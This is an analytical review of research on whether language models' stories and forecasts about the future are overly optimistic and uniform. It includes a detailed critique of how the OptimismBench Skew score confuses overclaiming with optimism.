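# Optimism and uniformity in language models' projections of the future

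## Scenarios, forecasts and what would count as optimism

People ask chat assistants about the future of companies, careers, laws and whole societies, with questions such as "How will my bakery be doing in three years?" These assistants run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. A common complaint is that things turn out well in their answers, and in much the same way each time. The claims about optimism and uniformity are separate, and testing either takes some preparation.

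The bakery question can get several kinds of answer. One is a number, such as a 70% chance that the shop will still be open. Another is a story, with a second oven, queues on Saturdays and a lease on the premises next door. A more detailed request might produce a set of stories: one where the bakery grows, one where it loses its morning customers to a new supermarket, and one where it closes when the rent goes up. All of these are projections. A forecast is a projection that states how likely an outcome is, so that later events can count as evidence for or against it. A scenario is a narrative of one plausible future, which its author writes as part of a set and does not present as the most likely. A single story reads like a scenario but isn't part of a set, and an owner who receives nothing else may well take it for a forecast.

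### Forecasts and scenarios

Forecasts can be wrong in a way that scenarios cannot. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, uses this case to illustrate his view that forecasts come close often enough to win trust, then fail when conditions shift, which is when planners need them most. A probability is harder to prove wrong than a growth figure. If a forecast gives a bakery a 70% chance of staying open and the bakery closes, the forecast may still have been a good one. Checking whether 70% was too high requires comparing a large number of such forecasts with what happened to the bakeries.

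*Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) reviews more than 400 full and partial definitions from the planning literature and finds more agreement than the field's complaints of confusion had suggested. It defines a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and as part of a set of meaningfully different alternatives. By this definition, a story in which a baker's hard work pays off is barely a scenario, because it leaves out outside forces such as rent, the price of flour and competition from the supermarket.

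The method became well known at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where Wack led the business-environment planners from 1971 to 1981. Their early scenarios varied the obvious uncertainties, such as economic growth and the taxes that oil-producing governments would charge, and managers could not use them. In September 1972, Wack's team presented six scenarios in two families. The A family assumed that the oil supply would be disrupted in 1975 and prices would rise sharply. Its scenarios differed in the remedy: private enterprise, government intervention, or none. The B family assumed that enough oil would somehow be available, which suited the business-as-usual outlook of many Shell managers.

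B3, one of the B scenarios, was nicknamed "three-miracles" because it needed three unlikely things to happen. The first was finding the necessary reserves in every oil province. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% for each province but thought it very small for all of them together. The second was that countries with more revenue than they could use would keep pumping as much oil as their customers wanted and leave the money in the bank, exposed to inflation. The third was a run of years without a war in the region, a natural disaster or an unexpected peak in demand, because no spare capacity would remain anywhere. Wack's team wrote B3 to show managers how much they normally took for granted. Shell used another B scenario, B2, in which everything positive was possible, as a check. It asked its larger operating companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios,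 and then to see how the same strategies would fare if the trouble never came.

The oil embargo began in October 1973, about two years before the date in the A family. That would count as an error in a forecast, but the scenarios were meant to be judged by whether managers had prepared for a disruption. By Wack's own estimate, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 set. Wack took part in the work and wrote his account more than a decade later. It shows that practitioners do not always keep scenarios and forecasts separate, since the team thought the A family was the most likely outcome and by 1973 treated the disruption as certain, except for its timing and size.

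*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, collects the criteria that analysts now apply. A scenario is plausible if it could happen, even if it is unlikely. It is internally consistent if the logics it combines agree, relevant if it bears on the decision its audience has to make, and challenging if it goes against what that audience conventionally expects. A set of scenarios is differentiated if its members differ in structure and are not just variations on one base case.

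Suppose the baker is deciding whether to sign a five-year lease. A scenario in which the shop thrives can pass every test that applies to a single scenario. It is plausible, relevant to the lease, and consistent as long as output does not double with one oven and no new staff. It is also challenging if she expects to fail. But suppose she is given three such scenarios, in which the bakery succeeds as a café, as a wholesaler and as a maker of wedding cakes. Each may be sound, but all three are variations on a base case in which things go well. If she was already hopeful, none of them challenges her, and they omit the scenario most relevant to the lease, in which takings do not cover the rent. Shell's B3 scenario would have failed the plausibility test, since Wack thought its supply figures impossible, and it was useful only because it was presented alongside the A family.

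These are practitioners' working standards, and Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, remark that there is little research on how to ensure the quality of a scenario. Some schools of planning also have other aims. Spaniol and Rowland mention *la prospective*, which works from preferred futures, and an optimistic scenario is not a fault when its owner asked for the future she hopes for. Using scenarios does not eliminate bias either. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* points out that policymakers who imagine possibilities instead of estimating probabilities avoid some errors of judgement but remain open to many others.

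### Three benchmarks for optimism

A projection is optimistic if it gives good outcomes a higher probability, or a larger share of the stories, than some benchmark supports. Calling a projection optimistic means little unless the speaker names the benchmark. For example, if nine in ten bakeries survived their next three years, a forecast that gave a bakery a 90% chance of surviving that long would be cheerful without being optimistic.

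The most demanding benchmark is what later happened. If an assistant gives each of a hundred bakeries an 80% chance of surviving three years, and fifty survive, it was too optimistic by 30 percentage points. Someone who cannot wait three years can instead use the base rate, the share of comparable bakeries that survived in the past. Psychologists call this kind of overestimate absolute optimism, and *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* illustrates it with a person who overestimates the chance of winning a lottery whose true odds are available. The benchmark works for forecasts but not for a single story with a happy ending, because the story makes no claim that the bakery's actual fate could refute.

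Stories are easier to compare with what people write or predict in response to the same request. If the bakery prospers in 40% of human authors' stories and 85% of a model's, the model's stories are more optimistic. This doesn't show which are more realistic, because the human authors may write too many happy endings or too many disasters.

The remaining benchmark is the model's own answers to equivalent questions. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asks a model for the probability that something succeeds and, separately, for the probability that it fails. The two figures should add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives the bakery a 70% chance of staying open and a 45% chance of closing. The first answer implies a 30% risk of closing, 15 points lower than the second, and *OptimismBench* counts this gap as optimism. The method doesn't require waiting for outcomes or recruiting a human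 panel, but a model that inflates the probability of whatever event the question mentions, good or bad, would show the same gap without favoring good news. "Overclaiming" is a safer name for the gap until further evidence rules this out.

The same forecast can be optimistic by one benchmark but not by another. For example, an assistant might give the bakery an 80% chance of being open in three years and, in a separate conversation, a 20% chance of having closed. A panel of people given the same request average 85%, and three years later half of the comparable bakeries are open. The assistant's two answers are consistent with each other, and its 80% forecast is slightly more pessimistic than the panel's but 30 points too optimistic compared with the actual outcomes.

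### Uniformity

Uniformity is how little projections differ when one model answers the same request many times, or when several models answer it. Measuring it doesn't require a standard of good and bad outcomes. The table shows four hypothetical models that each write ten stories about the bakery, in a trade where half of the comparable shops survive.

| | Much the same plot each time | A different plot each time |
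|---|---|---|
| **Nine of ten end well** | A loaf becomes famous online and the owner opens a second branch | A hospital contract, a baking school, a sale to a chain, a prize |
| **Nine of ten end badly** | The rent goes up in the second year and the shop closes | A fire, a partner's illness, a supermarket, a failed harvest |

Measured against the survival rate of one half, both models in the upper row are optimistic and both in the lower row are pessimistic. Each row has one model that repeats itself and one that does not, so a model can be optimistic and varied, or pessimistic and uniform. The models in the right-hand column are still uniform in one respect, because nearly all of each model's endings are about equally good or bad for the people concerned. A claim of uniformity therefore has to specify whether endings, plots or numbers stay the same.

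Whether uniformity is a fault depends on the kind of projection. If the evidence supports a probability of 50%, a good forecaster gives 50% every time, and any variation is noise. Scenarios need to differ, because someone who asks for ten and gets the same plot ten times has almost nothing to plan with.

### Optimism in people

The classic psychological study of optimism about the future is Weinstein (1980), *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, which asked 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events differed from those of their classmates. On the whole, the students rated their chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones. This cannot be right for the group as a whole, because its members' chances must average out to the group average.

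This design uses other people as the benchmark instead of outcomes, and *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) uses a thought experiment to show a weakness in it. In the usual version of the test, people compare their own risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Suppose a disease strikes 6% of people, and everyone knows their own future exactly. The 6% who will fall ill circle +3, and the 94% who will not might circle −1. The average is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism although nobody has made a mistake. This happens because the scale stops at +3, which is too low for the 6% to offset the 94%. Rare good events should produce apparent pessimism instead, but Weinstein's good events included fairly common ones such as owning a home. In five studies that controlled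 for such artefacts, Harris and colleagues found no remaining optimism.

FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that in 2020 Chan and Feldman repeated a related 1984 study by Weinstein and found the same pattern, with weaker effects. Their replication does not establish what causes the pattern, and the dispute over human optimism remains more open than popular accounts suggest.

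The human findings offer a comparison for language models and a possible origin for their optimism, because models learn from what people write. The link is loose. Weinstein's students rated their own lives against their classmates', whereas a model asked about a bakery is judging someone else's business. Hopeful owners may write hopefully about their shops, and a model that learns from such text may reproduce the hope. This is a conjecture about writing, which questionnaire ratings do not directly test.

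### How an assistant produces an answer

Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with a base model, which only predicts text. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next in a huge collection of text. Given the bakery question, a base model may continue with a reply or with more of the same imagined forum post, since either could follow such a line in its training text.

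Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually train it first on example conversations and then on human preferences. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to score answers as people would, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Post-training also has other parts, including practice on problems with checkable solutions. In the preference step, people compare projections before the outcome is known, so the step rewards whatever they like in a projection, and it rewards accuracy only as far as they can recognise it in advance.

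The finished assistant still works by assigning probabilities to tokens. To write an answer, the software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure, which is called sampling. A single early pick, such as "thriving" or "unfortunately", can change the rest of a story. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At a low temperature the same request produces nearly the same answer each time, and a higher one allows rarer continuations. Cho and Koshiyama ran each of their questions five to ten times per model, usually at a temperature of 0.7.

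The probability a model states in a forecast is easy to confuse with how often the model produces that outcome when sampled repeatedly. A model might write that the bakery has a 60% chance of surviving and yet, when asked for a story a hundred times, produce 95 in which it survives. The 95 in a hundred describes the model's behaviour, which an owner who asks only once cannot see.

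## How models' stories and descriptions of the future turn out

To see whether models' stories end more happily than people's, two groups of researchers compared many stories that models and people wrote from the same starting points.

### Endings in fiction

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, compared film plots with plots written by OpenAI's GPT-4. They collected Wikipedia synopses of 819 recent English-language films, leaving out well-known ones, whose plots GPT-4 might have learned in training. To disguise each film, they changed the names in its title and opening situation. They gave both to GPT-4 with the film's genre, and GPT-4 wrote its own synopsis, about as long as the original.

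Sixteen annotators with a background in English or story analysis sorted 440 of the synopses into seven story arcs, with three annotators reading each one. An arc traces how the protagonist's fortunes rise and fall, in a scheme that goes back to the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

| Story arc | The protagonist's fortunes | Film plots | GPT-4's plots |
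|---|---|---|---|
| Riches to Rags | A gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus | A fall, a rise and a final fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Rags to Riches | A gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| Man in a Hole | A crisis and a way out of it | The most common arc | More than half |

Riches to Rags and Oedipus together made up 23.9% of the film plots and 3.0% of GPT-4's. The full share of unhappy endings may be higher for both, because a third arc, Icarus, is a rise followed by a sharp drop. If the 440 synopses split about evenly between films and GPT-4, these percentages represent about fifty film plots and only six or seven from GPT-4. GPT-4's count is small, but chance is a poor explanation for a gap of that size.

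The main characters in the films felt worse than those in GPT-4's plots, and the gap widened from the midpoint to the end. Tian and colleagues measured this by having GPT-4 name three adjectives for the main character's emotions at every sentence, then looking up how positive each adjective was in a dictionary of word ratings. This is weaker evidence than the annotators' sorting, since GPT-4 was judging its own plots as well as the films'. But it fits the annotators' finding that GPT-4 brought in the major setback and the climax earlier than the films did. One annotator, interviewed after reading a number of GPT-4's stories, complained that the characters either make a plan and everything goes according to it, or settle a conflict by talking it out.

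GPT-4 could write a fall when asked. In a further test, the researchers requested particular story arcs, and GPT-4 produced them 54% of the time on average. They conclude that it struggles with negative plots such as Riches to Rags, where it succeeded only 33% of the time. But it succeeded 64% of the time with Oedipus and 67% with Icarus, which also end in a fall, and it did as badly with Cinderella, which ends happily, as with Riches to Rags. The shortage of falls in GPT-4's other plots therefore looks more like a default than an inability.

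Film plots are a selective benchmark, because a screenwriter needs trouble to hold an audience for two hours. Amateurs given the same title and opening might well write more happy endings. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz, 2024) uses amateur stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where users post premises and other users reply with stories. The researchers took about 97,000 premises with 272,600 human replies, and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write another 206,226 stories of around 500 words. They told the model that it was writing for Reddit and wanted readers to upvote its story, an aim the human writers presumably shared.

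Software then identified each story's protagonist, inferred words that described the character, and scored those words for positivity. GPT-3.5's protagonists scored between 0.74 and 0.85 standard deviations higher than the human writers', depending on the narrator's point of view and the protagonist's gender. They also scored as more powerful and less agitated. Because human writers given the same premise also differ from one another, Huang and colleagues split the human stories for each premise into two groups and compared them. The two groups were much closer to each other than to GPT-3.5's stories.

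These scores describe the protagonist, not the ending, so a brave and well-loved baker who loses her shop on the last page would still score high. That means the result supports the film comparison only indirectly. GPT-3.5's scores also varied less than the human ones, which may be a sign of uniformity, but the researchers had only about two of its stories per premise and say that a proper test would need many more. Forum users who write fiction for fun also aren't typical of people in general, and many of the premises are fantastical.

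Both comparisons used models from 2023, so their percentages may not hold for later models. Tian and colleagues expected their conclusions to apply to other companies' models, but GPT-4 was the only model whose stories they tested.

### One plot for 236 countries

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for "a 1500 word potential American story", then varied the nationality to collect fifty stories for each of 236 countries, or 11,800 in all. They found much the same plot, with a happy ending, for almost every country. The protagonist lives in or returns to a small town and resolves a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising a community event.

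In a typical American story, a woman returns to her home town after stressful years in the city and learns that people are leaving, or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a festival, the town survives, and she stays. In Norwegian stories, forest spirits warn a village girl of a threat to the community, and she too usually rallies her neighbours. One of the Ghanaian stories opens with weary elders and young people absorbed in their phones, and a festival of traditional dance solves the problem. Some Indian protagonists leave their village to get an education, though many of them come back. The Palestinian stories do contain a serious conflict, and the characters stand firm together, usually near an olive tree.

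All these stories end well, but "optimism" may not be the best word for what they share. The towns recover something they used to have but don't get rich, and the heroine gives up her career in the city to be part of it. Rettberg and Wigers call this a preference for stability over change and for tradition over growth.

Optimism and a preference for stability can be hard to tell apart. Suppose one model writes about the bakery opening a second branch and winning a contract with a hotel, and another writes about a threatened eviction, a street party in the shop's defence, and a bakery that carries on exactly as before. A researcher who counted surviving bakeries would rate the two models equally optimistic, although the business grows in only one story. A bakery that is already failing would make a better test, because an optimistic model would write its recovery, while a model that merely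 preferred stability would let it go on failing.

By that test, gpt-4o-mini's stories are not simply about stability, because many of the towns start in decline and end revived. Similarly, more than half of GPT-4's film plots were Man in a Hole stories, in which a crisis comes and the protagonist finds a way out. But Rags to Riches plots, which rise steadily, were also about three times as common as in the films, and a preference for stability cannot explain that. In both sets of stories, losses rarely last. Things may get better than they ever were or only return to normal, but either way, an owner who reads such a story to prepare for trouble will read about trouble that goes away.

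The evidence for the single plot also has weaknesses. Rettberg and Wigers published the study before peer review. They combined word counts with close reading, mainly of the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories. For other countries they read a sample, stopping when more stories added nothing new, usually after about ten. They consider human fiction far more diverse, though they grant that Hallmark's television films are also very similar to one another. Their dataset contains only the model's stories, so it can't test that comparison. The request may also explain some of the nostalgia, since asking for a "Norwegian story" invites fjords and folklore in a way that asking for a story about a Norwegian software company would not.

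### Descriptions of 2050

A story does not necessarily show what its writer expects to happen. People who write murder mysteries, for example, do not expect their neighbours to be murdered. Asking models directly about the future comes closer to what the baker wants to know.

Lantta (2025) collected 108 descriptions of the year 2050 for a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050*. The descriptions came from ChatGPT running GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. A third of the requests were for a possible future, a third for a probable one and a third for a preferable one. None gave more detail than "Describe a probable future in 2050." Most of the answers were bulleted lists covering several areas of life.

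Lantta found the vast majority of the descriptions very hopeful and "even excessively optimistic". This is one reader's judgement, because the thesis is about religion and its systematic coding covers religious and secular themes, not how well things turn out. One third of the descriptions answered requests for a preferable future and were supposed to be pleasant, so only the other 72 can count as evidence of optimism.

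Not all of those 72 futures were cheerful. The probable ones included more dystopias than the possible or preferable ones. In one, from ChatGPT, traditional cultures and languages vanish under globalisation, corporate dominance and mass displacement. In another, from Gemini, people struggle to find meaning in a world of artificial intelligence and virtual experience. Lantta's prompts may have contributed to such answers. After the first description in each conversation, Lantta then asked three times for "another" future, and a model that had already described a pleasant 2050 could comply by describing a grim one.

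The theme counts also suggest that the models distinguished between probable and preferable futures. Transhumanist ideas, such as greatly extended lifespans and superintelligent machines, appeared in 24 of the 36 probable futures but in only 18 of the 36 preferable ones. Ideas about living in harmony with nature appeared in 5 of the probable futures and 22 of the preferable ones. Lantta reads the probable futures as perhaps the most confident of all about technology. A text can be optimistic about technology and still describe a society that few people would choose. Lantta also worries that readers who believed the probable futures might stop working on problems such as climate change.

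Lantta compares the models with earlier surveys of young people in Finland and the United States. The young people were often hopeful about their own lives but very pessimistic about the world, whereas the models were hopeful about the world. The comparison is suggestive but rough, because the survey respondents answered different questions and one survey dates from the 1990s. It also doesn't show whether the young people or the models are closer to the truth about 2050.

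The thesis addresses uniformity more directly. Lantta originally planned to start a new conversation for every request, but the same prompt then produced futures too similar to be useful, so Lantta began asking for "another" one. The 108 texts are therefore more varied than repeated first answers would have been, but they differed mostly in the details. Practically all of them expressed confidence in technology and emphasized cultural diversity, and the three companies' models gave broadly similar accounts. In an informal test for a blog post, Softcoded's *The Next Big Thing is Me*, GPT's answers were uniform but not hopeful. It rated humanity's future "mixed" every time, whether it had first received a history of triumphs or one of disasters.

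Descriptions of the future can also differ in which changes they include. In *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, for example, Fazelpour and Magnani (2025) used ChatGPT to ask DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, for variations on a picture of Iranian girls standing in front of their school in 2040. Schoolgirls had been central to the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests against Iran's compulsory hijab laws and wider restrictions on women. The pictures showed holographic tablets, drones, greener buildings and high-tech uniforms, but the political and social order stayed the same. Before drawing, the system expanded the request into a longer text, which showed the same pattern.

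Fazelpour and Magnani call this an informal test, not a systematic audit, and they do not diagnose the cause. The test covers one country and one kind of scene. The request mentions only girls, so the absence of boys from the school is weak evidence about the system. The hijab is better evidence because the request did not ask for it.

The example shows that a future has to be judged good or bad for particular people. A school with drones and holographic tablets is a bright future to someone who cares mainly about technology, but to the protesters it is a future in which they lost. A researcher who scored the pictures for cheerful words or smiling faces would record optimism, while one who checked whether the girls had got what they were demanding would record the opposite. The preference for stability that Rettberg and Wigers found in fiction has a drawback here, because carrying on as before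 is a good outcome only for people who were already content.

Tian and colleagues compared how well models' and people's film plots turn out for the characters. Neither Lantta nor Fazelpour and Magnani compared models' futures in this way with human answers to the same request. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) survey work that applies theories of narrative to language models. They find that research on generating narratives lags behind research on understanding them, and that non-fiction is one of the areas where it lags. A study closer to the baker's question would give people and current models the same request about a real kind of business, then have readers who did not know the source of each answer judge how the business's owner, staff and customers fared.

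## Testing for optimism with paired questions

OptimismBench tests language models for optimism by asking paired questions about success and failure and checking the probabilities a model gives against each other. Readers, by contrast, can judge a story too cheerful only by comparing it with other stories. Cho and Koshiyama report that fourteen of the sixteen models they tested are optimistic. The scores are stable, but they measure overclaiming, which a model can do without favouring good outcomes, so they don't directly support the complaint that assistants expect things to go well.

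### Sixty scenarios, each asked twice

Cho and Koshiyama wrote sixty short scenarios, ten in each of six areas: study, business, work projects, public policy, health habits and everyday life. In one, the owner of a neighbourhood clothing store is deciding whether to sell online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online store, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering online. The researchers give a model this text and ask it to estimate, from 0 to 100, the probability that the online channel becomes profitable. Separately, they give it the same text and ask for the probability that the channel does not become profitable. The scenarios contain no statistics and have no real outcome, and the researchers aimed for cases where a reasonable estimate could fall anywhere between 20% and 80%.

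They then combine the two answers into a score called Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success that the failure estimate implies. A positive Skew, which Cho and Koshiyama call optimism, means the model's direct estimate of success is higher than the implied one. They call a negative Skew pessimism.

The sixteen models come from eight providers. Averaged over the sixty scenarios, their scores range from +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to −7.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has the only other negative score, −5.1, while the company's smaller Haiku 4.5 scores +6.1. All sixteen scores differ from zero by more than chance would explain. The researchers treated answers of exactly 50 as refusals and excluded them, but including them changes no model's score by more than 1.3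 points.

Changing the temperature or the general instructions did not change the sign of any rechecked score. When Cho and Koshiyama put the scenarios to seventeen models in six languages, the scores varied nearly five times as much between models as between languages. Skew therefore measures a real and persistent property of each model.

### What a positive score means

Taking away the brackets in the formula gives

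Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Success and failure now play the same role, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score. The table shows the formula's score for five pairs of answers.

| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 45 | +15 | Optimistic |
| 45 | 70 | +15 | Optimistic |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | Unbiased |
| 70 | 15 | −15 | Pessimistic |
| 72 | 20 | −8 | Pessimistic |

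A model that gives the bakery a 45% chance of staying open and a 70% chance of closing gets the same "optimistic" score as a model that reverses the two figures. A model that gives it a 90% chance of staying open and a 10% chance of closing gets a perfect score, even if only half of such bakeries stay open, which would make its forecast 40 points too high.

The last two pairs come from Cho and Koshiyama's paper. In the abstract, they illustrate the kind of distortion they are looking for with estimates of 70 and 15 for a startup's success and failure, which their formula scores as pessimistic. The pair 72 and 20 comes from an example in the appendix, where GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, estimates a student's chances of passing and failing an exam. They calculate a score of −8 and describe the response as pessimistic. Yet GPT-5.4 put the student's chance of passing at 72% when asked directly, while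 its 20% estimate for failing implies an 80% chance of passing.

The formula takes one answer as the standard for the other. But a model that answers 70 and 45 may be overstating either the bakery's chance of staying open or its risk of closing, and we can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

A little algebra shows what happens to optimism in this calculation. Let *p* be the probability of success that a model would give without any bias. Suppose it adds *y* points to whatever event the question mentions, and also adds *w* points to good outcomes and takes *w* points from bad ones. Its answers are then

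P(success) = *p* + *y* + *w*

P(failure) = (100 − *p*) + *y* − *w*

Their sum minus 100 is 2*y*, because the optimism, *w*, cancels out and leaves only the overclaiming. Optimism could still affect Skew if it were lopsided, for example if a model raised its estimates of success without lowering its estimates of failure. But overclaiming would give the same score, so Skew alone cannot be used to distinguish the two.

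Other researchers use the same sum to test whether probabilities are coherent, without drawing conclusions about optimism. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents P(A) + P(not A) − 1 as such a test and describes how GPT-4's judgements deviate systematically from the rules of probability, much as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, discuss explanations from psychology in which a coherent underlying probability is distorted by noise or by a small number of mental samples, neither of which requires a preference for good news. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) applied such tests to a model called Jev, whose probabilities for three mutually exclusive possibilities added up to 0.14 too much. Most of Jev's remaining inconsistency between statements and their negations came from the same tendency to endorse single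 statements too readily.

Cho and Koshiyama present keeping the sign of such deviations as their advance. They point out that Zhu and Griffiths reported only the size, as did Freedman and Toni (2025) in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*. The sign shows whether a model's two answers add up to more or less than 100, but not whether the model leans towards the good outcome or the bad one.

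### The two estimates taken separately

The paper best answers this objection by splitting Skew into its two parts. Cho and Koshiyama report how far a model's average success estimate and average failure estimate each lie from 50. They use the term "classical optimism" only when the success estimate is above 50 and the failure estimate is below it. The reverse is pessimism, and a model with both estimates above 50 shows "compound overclaim". Unlike Skew, this scheme distinguishes a model with a success estimate of 70 and a failure estimate of 45 from one with the two numbers swapped.

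They publish the breakdown for six models, from a smaller trial with five runs per question. The last column below averages a model's direct estimate of the chance of success with 100 minus its estimate of the chance of failure. In the algebra above, this average equals *p* + *w*, so it includes any optimism but not overclaiming.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Chance of success from both answers |
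|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47 |

None of the six fits the paper's definition of classical optimism. GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 all rate failure as more likely than success, yet all three are among the fourteen optimists in the headline result. Haiku and Pro also meet the paper's definition of pessimism, though Haiku's success estimate is so close to 50 that it is weak evidence of pessimism. Sonnet, the most pessimistic model by Skew, gives plans about the same chance of success as Haiku and a slightly better one than Pro. Its Skew is lower because its two answers add up to about 92, while theirs add up to more than 100.

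Cho and Koshiyama accept this reading for GPT-5.4-mini, attributing its positive Skew to inflation of both estimates rather than to directional optimism. Their discussion gives the model's figures as 56.7 for success and 56.4 for failure. These differ slightly from the figures in the table, but they have the same sum and support the same conclusion. Cho and Koshiyama do not apply this point to the headline count, which is based on Skew alone.

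Cho and Koshiyama describe Sonnet as underestimating opportunities but nearly accurate about risks, because its failure estimate is close to 50%. That would be right if half the plans failed, but the scenarios are invented and have no outcomes. The table's last column also has no outcomes to compare against. All six models put the average chance of success between 46% and 51%, and whether that is optimistic depends on how often a store like the one in the scenario makes money online. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that Skew measures internal consistency, and they advise readers to compare its size between models instead of treating it as an error in percentage points. This is reasonable advice about size, but it does not justify saying that a model underestimates opportunities or is nearly accurate about risks.

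Because Skew adds two answers together, a difference in Skew between two models is twice the average difference per answer. In the health scenarios, GPT-5.4-mini scores +19.9 and Sonnet −10.2, a gap of about 30 points in Skew and 15 points per answer. Cho and Koshiyama mistakenly take this to mean that the two models' answers about whether someone will keep exercising differ by 30 points.

### The remaining experiments

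Most of Cho and Koshiyama's further experiments remain useful as evidence about overclaiming. In one, they gave the models fifteen questions that stated the relevant probability or made it easy to calculate, such as an applicant's chance of entering a graduate programme that accepts 25% of applicants. Every model reported the right figure, and the average Skew was zero. The researchers conclude that the distortion appears only when a model has to construct a probability itself. This suggests including the local survival rate in the baker's question. The experiment does not show how well a model would combine that rate with the details of her shop, since repeating the number was enough to answer correctly.

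Another experiment compared eleven base models with the chat assistants post-trained from them. Each base model and its assistant have the same architecture and initial training, so they differ mainly in post-training. The table gives the sum of the two average answers, which is 100 plus Skew. A coherent model would have a sum of 100.

| Model | Base model | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 114.6 | 109.0 |
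| Qwen3-1.7B | 87.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.4 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 116.1 | 102.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 116.1 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.3 | 107.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.6 | 118.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 101.9 | 121.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.9 | 112.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 82.5 | 136.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 108.0 | 105.2 |

The sum fell in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and rose in all four from Meta's Llama family. If each pair were equally likely to move either way, the probability of all five falling would be 1 in 32, and of all four rising 1 in 16. Those odds somewhat overstate the evidence, because models in one family share much of their training and so are not independent. The Llama-3.1 base models also gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11%. Still, the shifts of 15 to 41 points in the Llama family are large, and they are good evidence that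 post-training changes how a model answers paired questions.

Cho and Koshiyama say that post-training made Llama models more optimistic, but the comparison does not separate success estimates from failure estimates, so the Llama assistants may just rate any event as more likely than before. Post-training also did not reliably make models more coherent. It brought the sum of the two estimates closer to 100 in five pairs and moved it further away in six, including two Qwen pairs. The researchers hypothesize, but have not tested, that Alibaba's training rewarded truthfulness more heavily while Meta's rewarded helpfulness.

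The researchers also added a sentence of good or bad news to a scenario, for example that a startup had kept several customers for multiple contract cycles, or that its expenses were rising almost as fast as its revenue. Good news raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, and bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. A good forecaster would also change its estimates somewhat, because loyal customers are evidence that a startup will survive. The larger response to good news could be a sign of optimism, but only if the good and bad sentences were equally strong evidence, and there is no sign that the researchers matched them.

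*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gave models evidence, at three matched strengths, that a patient was improving or deteriorating. Bad news had the larger effect. With strong evidence, worsening signs moved the estimated risk of needing a ventilator proportionally more in 67% of comparisons, and improving signs did so in 27%. Caution may be more natural in estimating that risk than in judging a startup's prospects, but the result still counts against a general tendency to give good news more weight.

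In studies of learning, "optimism bias" can also mean learning more from outcomes that are better than expected than from those that are worse. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found this pattern in language models, but its simulations indicate that unequal learning was the rational strategy in the tasks it used. This finding is not evidence that models overrate anyone's plans.

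Cho and Koshiyama ran two more experiments to find the source of the bias. In one, they tested for sycophancy by rewording the scenarios so that the person in them was a stranger, "you", or a close friend asking for advice. The results changed by less than two points in the models they tested, and they conclude that sycophancy is not the cause. But if those points are points of Skew, the test would miss ordinary flattery. A model that raised a friend's chance of success from 60% to 70% and lowered the chance of failure from 40% to 30% would have a Skew of zero in both cases.

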